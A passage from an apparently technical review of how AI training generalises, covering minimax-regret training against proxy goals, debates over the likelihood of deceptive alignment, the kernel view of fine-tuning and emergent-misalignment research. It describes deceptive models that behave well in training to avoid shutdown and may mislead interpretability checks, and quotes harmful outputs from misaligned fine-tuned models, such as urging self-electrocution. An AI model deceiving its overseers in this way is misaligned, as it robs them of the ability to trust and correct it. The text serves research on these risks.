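The other theorem is that any policy within δ of the minimax-regret optimum has an average return within δ of the best on every mix of levels, including the deployment mix. The theorem assumes that the agent can see which level it is in, so some policy is optimal on every level, with zero regret. A policy within δ of this optimum has regret of at most δ on each level, and therefore on any mix. The proxy-following policy in the example has a regret of 1 on the distinguishing levels, so it is excluded. If the agent cannot see everything about the level, a similar bound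 holds after allowing for the regret that no single policy can avoid.

#### Experiments in three mazes

Abdel Sadek and colleagues tested the idea in three simulated mazes. In one, the proxy for reaching the cheese was the top left corner, and in another it was a dish. The third had 3 keys and 10 chests on ordinary levels, and 10 keys and 3 chests on distinguishing levels. The share of distinguishing levels ranged from 0.001% to 10%, with 0% and 100% for comparison.

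In the corner and key mazes, agents given ordinary training pursued the proxy goal until levels that distinguish it from the intended goal made up around 10% of training. In the dish maze about 1% was enough, and much longer training slightly improved robustness, as one would expect if rare conflicting examples act slowly. In the coin game 2% had been enough, so the threshold depends on the task.

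The regret-based methods needed fewer distinguishing levels in most cases. In the corner maze, all of them learned to find the cheese when 1% of levels were distinguishing. The most effective method combined an exact calculation of the best possible return with an adversary that also edits levels to make similar ones. It worked in all three mazes at every nonzero share tested, down to one distinguishing level in 100,000.

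That exact calculation relied on an algorithm that solved each maze, which designers will not have for most real tasks. The practical alternative estimates the best possible return on a level from the highest return the agent has achieved there. In the key maze, this estimate misled the adversary because the agent was unlikely to reach a high return by chance on levels with few chests. With this estimate, the level-editing method did worse than ordinary training.

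When there were no distinguishing levels to start with, the adversary had nothing to amplify, but it could still prevent the failure if its edits could create such levels. Minimax-regret training thus moves probe inputs into the training set rather than making a network extrapolate better. This works only if the designers' simulator can produce those inputs and the reward is correct on them. Abdel Sadek and colleagues state both assumptions. Plaut, in *AI Safety via Generalization and Caution*, argues that distribution shift is inevitable in general settings and that no "universally correct" reward function fixed in advance can deal with the resulting uncertainty.

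Another option is for the agent to ask for help in unfamiliar situations. In the coin game, Trinh and Nguyen found that asking a supervisor consistently improved performance. But when the decision to ask was based on the agent's internal state, the agent asked only after it had made mistakes. If the network does not represent the coin, its internal state does not show that the coin is in a new place.

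### Deceptive goals

The most worrying case is an agent that behaves well in training because doing so serves a goal its designers didn't intend. Shah and colleagues compare a model that does what its designers intend with a deceptive one, which pursues something else but knows it could be shut down for misbehaving. The two act identically in training, even if the reward is perfect.

The theory supports part of this concern. More data from the same source cannot distinguish the two models, and inputs that could are unusually hard to create, because the model must judge that it can act without being stopped. Minimax-regret training would need levels that convince the model of this, and a reward that detects what it then does. Shah and colleagues suggest examining the model's internal computation, which could differ between the two models even where their actions are the same. They add that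 a deceptive model might learn to mislead these methods too.

But none of the theorems described so far gives a probability that training produces such a model. They concern functions of a few variables, or kernels and norms that nobody can yet connect to a network that reasons about its own training.

#### The argument from counting goals

Some researchers try to estimate the risk by counting the goals that would make a model behave well in training. Evan Hubinger, in *How likely is deceptive alignment?* (2022), argued that few goals lead a model to behave well because it shares its designers' aims, while almost any long-term goal gives a sufficiently capable model a reason to behave well until it is safe to stop. If many more of the models that fit the training data are deceptive, training seems likely to find one. Joe Carlsmith, in *Scheming AIs* (2023), distinguished a strict version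 of this argument, in which the count is a guide to probability, from a "hazy" one, in which there only seem to be many ways to end up with a schemer, so the possibility deserves substantial weight until someone gives a reason to dismiss it. He put the probability of scheming at roughly 25% for goal-directed systems that are capable of it and trained with standard methods.

Nora Belrose and Quintin Pope replied in *Counting arguments provide no evidence for AI doom* (2024) that the same reasoning would also predict that trained networks fail on test data, because the vast majority of functions that fit a training set do. In practice, trained networks usually succeed. They also objected to the picture of a network with a separate slot that could hold any goal. The coin agents fit that picture badly because their actor and critic learned different proxies, though these agents are far simpler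 than the systems in dispute.

The results above support the critics' narrow point that counting the policies that fit the training data does not by itself predict which one a network learns. In the one-dimensional coin game, changing the scale a from 0.8 to 1.25 leaves the set of fitting policies unchanged but reverses which one a linear network learns. However, the critics' comparison with overfitting does not show that deception is unlikely. Networks do well on test data from the training distribution, but deceptive and intended policies both do well there. This success is evidence of a bias against functions that fail on ordinary inputs, but it does not show what networks do on probe inputs.

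Defenders of the argument can also weight each solution by its simplicity or its volume in parameter space, and Hubinger's version already appeals to simplicity. The number of solutions then matters only in combination with their weights. Suppose there are 1,000 deceptive goals, and the networks pursuing each one occupy a volume 2²⁰ times smaller than those pursuing the intended goal. Together, the deceptive networks occupy about a thousandth of the volume of the intended ones. If each volume is only 2⁵ times smaller, they occupy about 31 times the volume of the intended ones. The conclusion therefore depends on a ratio that nobody has measured. Volume estimates like those of Scherlis and Belrose do not provide it, because the volume they measure can include networks that would behave differently when not being watched.

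## Language models outside their fine-tuning data

Pretraining teaches a language model to predict the next word in a huge collection of text, so the model can already imitate many kinds of writer before fine-tuning. Fine-tuning often adds only a few thousand examples, which are too few to build most abilities from nothing but can change which existing behaviours the model produces.

When a language model is fine-tuned, the starting function f₀ in the kernel formula is the pretrained model instead of a random network, so the model keeps its old answer to any prompt whose kernel value with every fine-tuning example is zero. The kernel also comes from the pretrained weights, so features learned in pretraining determine which prompts count as similar. This holds only if fine-tuning stays in the kernel regime.

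### Does fine-tuning act like kernel regression?

*A Kernel-Based View of Language Model Fine-Tuning* (Malladi, Wettig and colleagues, 2022) tested this on RoBERTa-base, an early language model that fills in missing words. The paper used 14 classification tasks with 16 or 64 examples per class, and phrased each as a blank to fill. After a film review, for instance, the model had to complete "It was ..." with "great" or "terrible". On 12 of the tasks, kernel regression with the pretrained model's gradients consistently did about as well as fine-tuning. With 16 examples per class, its accuracy on one set of film reviews was 88.3%, compared with 89.0% for fine-tuning.

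Similar accuracy does not prove that the two methods learn the same function, so Malladi and colleagues also checked whether a linear approximation around the pretrained weights captured at least half of the improvement from fine-tuning, and whether the kernel stayed roughly fixed. Eight tasks consistently passed. The second check was lenient because it only required the average relative change in the kernel's entries to be below 2.

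The kernel did worst at sorting questions by type, with 56.0% accuracy against 80.3% for fine-tuning. The prompt for that task was just a colon, which may have given the model too little indication of the task. That explanation fits the paper's theorem, which assumes that a sufficiently wide pretrained model already solves the task when given a suitable prompt, so fine-tuning hardly needs to change the weights.

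Developers can also push fine-tuning towards the kernel regime. Rahimi Afzal, Esmaeilbeig and colleagues (2026), in *Linearization Explains Fine-Tuning in Large Language Models*, add a penalty of (λ/2)‖θ − θ₀‖² for moving away from the pretrained weights θ₀. With squared loss and a model that is smooth enough near θ₀, they show that the weights move by at most

2L‖f₀(X) − Y‖(1 − e^(−λt))/λ

in training time t, where L limits how fast the outputs change with the weights. This levels off as t grows, whereas the bound without a penalty keeps rising. Their bound on the gap between the fine-tuned model and its linear approximation is less reassuring. It covers only the training inputs, and it grows with training time even with the penalty.

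Larger models give mixed results. In *Mining Useful General Data for Low-Resource Domain Adaptation* (2025), Wang, Liu and colleagues tracked the kernels of Llama-3 and Qwen3, each with about 8 billion parameters, during fine-tuning with LoRA, which trains a small set of added weights. The kernels changed in overall size, but their cosine similarity to the initial kernels stayed above 0.99. A change in size alone does not affect the function that fits the data exactly, because multiplying K by a constant multiplies K(x, X) and divides K(X, X)⁻¹ by that constant.

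The cosine can stay high despite important changes to the kernel when one pattern dominates it. In the kernel that Jacot and colleagues measured on handwritten digits, deleting the second-largest pattern would leave a cosine above 0.999.

Some large fine-tuning runs clearly leave the kernel regime. *On the Primacy Bias in RLVR Training* compares published models with linear approximations around the models they started from. The KL divergence between model and approximation, which is zero when the two give identical probabilities, was between 0.04 and 0.13 for four models trained by reinforcement learning, but 12.7 and 17.9 for two trained on example answers. Part of the difference may come from how much each model changed, since a linear approximation is always accurate for a small enough change. The approximation also began to fail when reinforcement learning on hard problems continued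 for longer.

Malladi and colleagues tested only new examples of the tasks they had trained on. Their results therefore do not show whether the kernel predicts how fine-tuning changes answers on unrelated subjects, where fine-tuning can have large effects.

### Emergent misalignment

In 2025, Betley and colleagues fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4o on 6,000 requests for Python code paired with answers that contained security vulnerabilities. The model then gave harmful answers to questions unrelated to programming, an effect the researchers called emergent misalignment. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues, 2026) reports that these answers included telling users to electrocute themselves, suggesting violence as a way to make quick money and advocating the eradication of humanity. The training answers were themselves bad, whereas in goal misgeneralisation the training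 reward is correct. The effect's spread so far beyond code needs an explanation.

In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025) repeated the experiment at OpenAI with matched controls. They generated secure and insecure answers to the same coding requests. For each of eight other fields, including health, law and car maintenance, they generated 6,000 questions, with correct, subtly wrong and obviously wrong answers to each. They then tested the fine-tuned models on 44 prompts that might elicit misaligned behaviour.

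Models trained on the wrong answers became broadly misaligned, while those trained on the correct answers did not. When asked for ten ways to make money quickly, a model trained on bad car advice began its list with robbing a bank. Bad advice caused more misalignment than insecure code, and subtly wrong advice caused slightly more than obviously wrong advice.

Fine-tuning on wrong advice also made a version of GPT-4o without safety training broadly misaligned, so the effect does not depend on undoing that training. Before fine-tuning, this version had a misalignment score of 7%, which came from a few narrow kinds of answer. Reinforcement learning that rewarded a reasoning model for wrong answers had the same effect. A reward contains much less information than a written answer, so Wang and colleagues suggest that broad misalignment is easy to specify, perhaps because the model already represents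 it.

Domingues and colleagues tested eight open models on 13 fine-tuning datasets, using 3,202 test items covering eight behaviours, such as deception and discrimination. They left out items on the same subject as the fine-tuning data. For 12 of the datasets, they also trained controls on the same prompts with good answers, which showed almost no increase in misalignment. Models with nearly the same overall rate of misalignment could misbehave in very different ways. Domingues and colleagues trained each model only once on each dataset, so the results do not show how much the random seed matters.

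Fine-tuning on good answers can also cause broad misalignment. In *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned models on human-written answers to chemistry questions from a public website. Both the most upvoted and the most downvoted answers caused broad misalignment, though the downvoted ones caused more.

Reported misalignment rates depend heavily on the test questions, the model that judges the answers and the threshold for counting an answer as misaligned, so rates from different studies are hard to compare.

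### The broad solution as the easier one

A model could in principle learn to write insecure code without changing its other behaviour. Turner, Soligo and colleagues argue that this narrow solution is harder to reach than a broad one that changes other behaviour too, because the broad solution fits the training data with smaller weight changes and is more stable.

A small linear model shows how this resembles the minimum-norm argument. Suppose that fine-tuning can change two weights. One makes harmful answers more likely on every prompt, and the other does so only on requests for code. Let the gradient of the harmfulness score be (a, 1) on requests for code and (a, 0) on all other prompts. If training has to raise the score by 1 on requests for code, the minimum-norm solution also raises it on every other prompt, by

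a²/(a² + 1).

With a = 3 this is 0.9, so most of the change spreads. The narrow solution, which changes only the code weight, requires about 3.2 times as much total movement. With a = 1/3, only 0.1 of the change spreads.

If the training data also include other prompts with harmless answers, the general weight must stay at zero and only the narrow solution fits. The result is different if those examples are added in a second round of training. With a = 3, the first round ends with a general weight of 0.3 and a narrow weight of 0.1, and the second removes the general weight. This reduces the score on other prompts to zero, but it also reduces the score on requests for code from 1 to 0.1. Wang and colleagues found that fine-tuning on 200 benign examples was enough to remove the broad misalignment caused by insecure code. If language models behave like the linear model here, such training could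 also undo much of the insecure coding.

This argument does not explain why a should be large. It also does not explain why the model becomes malicious rather than careless, since "give careless answers" would apply to every prompt too. Researchers can compare the two solutions' weight changes only after finding both, so they cannot use the comparison to predict the effect of a new dataset. The minimum-norm result strictly applies only in the kernel regime, and fine-tuning may leave that regime.

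Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues looked for narrower solutions by varying how the learning rate changed while they fine-tuned a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model on risky financial advice. None of the resulting models behaved clearly better elsewhere with a similar or lower training loss. This is consistent with the broad solution being easier, although they tried only a limited set of learning-rate schedules.

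### A persona inferred from the data

Another explanation is that pretraining text contains many kinds of speaker, and bad answers are evidence about which kind is speaking. The speaker's character affects answers on every subject. Suppose the odds that the speaker is malicious rather than helpful start at 1 to 1,000, and a malicious speaker is twice as likely to give each insecure answer. After ten such answers, the odds of a malicious speaker are slightly better than even. This example shows how a narrow dataset could support a broad conclusion, although fine-tuning does not literally perform this calculation.

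Wang and colleagues looked for such personas inside GPT-4o. They used a sparse autoencoder, which breaks a model's internal activity into many directions, only a few of which are active at once. They found the directions whose activity increased most after fine-tuning on wrong answers, then tested the effect of strengthening or weakening each one. Strengthening one direction, which they associate with a "toxic persona", made the original model misaligned, and weakening it made the fine-tuned models less misaligned. OpenAI's *Helpful assistant features suppress emergent misalignment* describes a direction linked to the ordinary assistant persona. This direction lost more activity than any other in misaligned models, and strengthening it reduced the misalignment score to below 1%.

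These experiments are good evidence that the directions influence behaviour, but they do not explain why insecure code changes the directions' activity. The persona account is also compatible with the minimum-norm one, because a persona that affects every answer would act like the general weight with a large value of *a*.

Li, Dai and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical*, argue that fine-tuned models have not simply adopted an evil persona. They compared four models fine-tuned on insecure code with the same models instructed to act evil. The fine-tuned models gave more harmful answers to prompts that were more similar to the training data, with an average rank correlation of −0.75 between distance from that data and harmfulness. With the evil instruction, the average was −0.08, but the values ranged from −0.66 to +0.69, and for one model, Olmo, the correlation was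 as strong as with fine-tuning. The fine-tuned models could also have a persona that is more active on some prompts than on others.

Their evidence against a single direction for misalignment is stronger. An Olmo model fine-tuned on bad medical advice gave misaligned answers 4.5% of the time. Removing the direction associated with its own misalignment reduced the rate to 1.3%, whereas removing the direction found in an Olmo model trained on insecure code raised the rate to 15.3%.

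Misalignment can spread through data with no obvious connection to a persona. In *Language models transmit behavioural traits through hidden signals in data*, researchers fine-tuned GPT-4.1 on insecure code and then had it generate number sequences. They removed any sequence containing a number with bad associations, such as 666, but training another model on the rest could still make it misaligned.

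If both models start from the same weights, the kernel view gives one possible explanation. Suppose fine-tuning changes the first model's weights by w. If the second model learns to match the first model's outputs on the number prompts, its minimum-norm weight change is the projection of w onto the span of the gradients at those prompts. This change is never opposed to w, and it alters the output on every prompt whose gradient is not orthogonal to it.

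### Changing the form of the training data

Li and colleagues also changed the format of the training data while keeping the content. They rewrote bad medical advice and unusual aesthetic preferences as coding tasks, and insecure code as advice. In one original example, a user asks what kind of music the model likes, and the model answers with out-of-tune recorder solos. In the coding version, the user asks for a function that returns the model's favourite kind of music, and the function returns the same answer.

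The coding versions caused 52.5% less misalignment on average. A kernel account would predict this, because the test questions were more like requests for advice than requests for code.

They tested the role of similarity more directly with 822 prompts and 12 combinations of model and dataset. They measured how far each prompt was from the average training prompt in the model's internal representations before fine-tuning. The rank correlation between this distance and the harmfulness of the answers after fine-tuning averaged −0.73. This figure overstates how well distance predicts the answer to a single prompt, because they averaged harmfulness over groups of up to 20 prompts and reported the layer with the strongest correlation. Distance between representations is also only a rough substitute for the NTK, which compares gradients.

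Distance poorly predicted the effects of smaller changes in wording. Adding random tokens to the end of a question could shift the average harmfulness score by 50 points or more on a 100-point scale. The correlation between these shifts and distance was only −0.06 to −0.12 in the three models tested.

Domingues and colleagues cite a 2026 finding by Dubiński and colleagues that, after some attempted remedies, models pass standard tests but still misbehave when a prompt contains certain cues. The linear model has a similar weakness because training on harmless answers to other prompts leaves the code weight at 1. An unrelated question that looks like a coding task could therefore still get a harmful answer.

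Betley and colleagues discovered emergent misalignment by accident, so it was not a successful prediction of any theory. Li and colleagues had more reason to expect the effect of format. They ran the experiment because they had noticed that open-ended prompts tended to be closer to the advice datasets than to insecure code. But they present no forecast of how large the effect would be.

Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues came closer to a quantitative prediction. They could account for 20% to 50% of the variation between prompts in how well aligned the answers were after fine-tuning, using the model's internal activity on each prompt before fine-tuning. However, they needed scores from models that had already been fine-tuned to fit this relationship.
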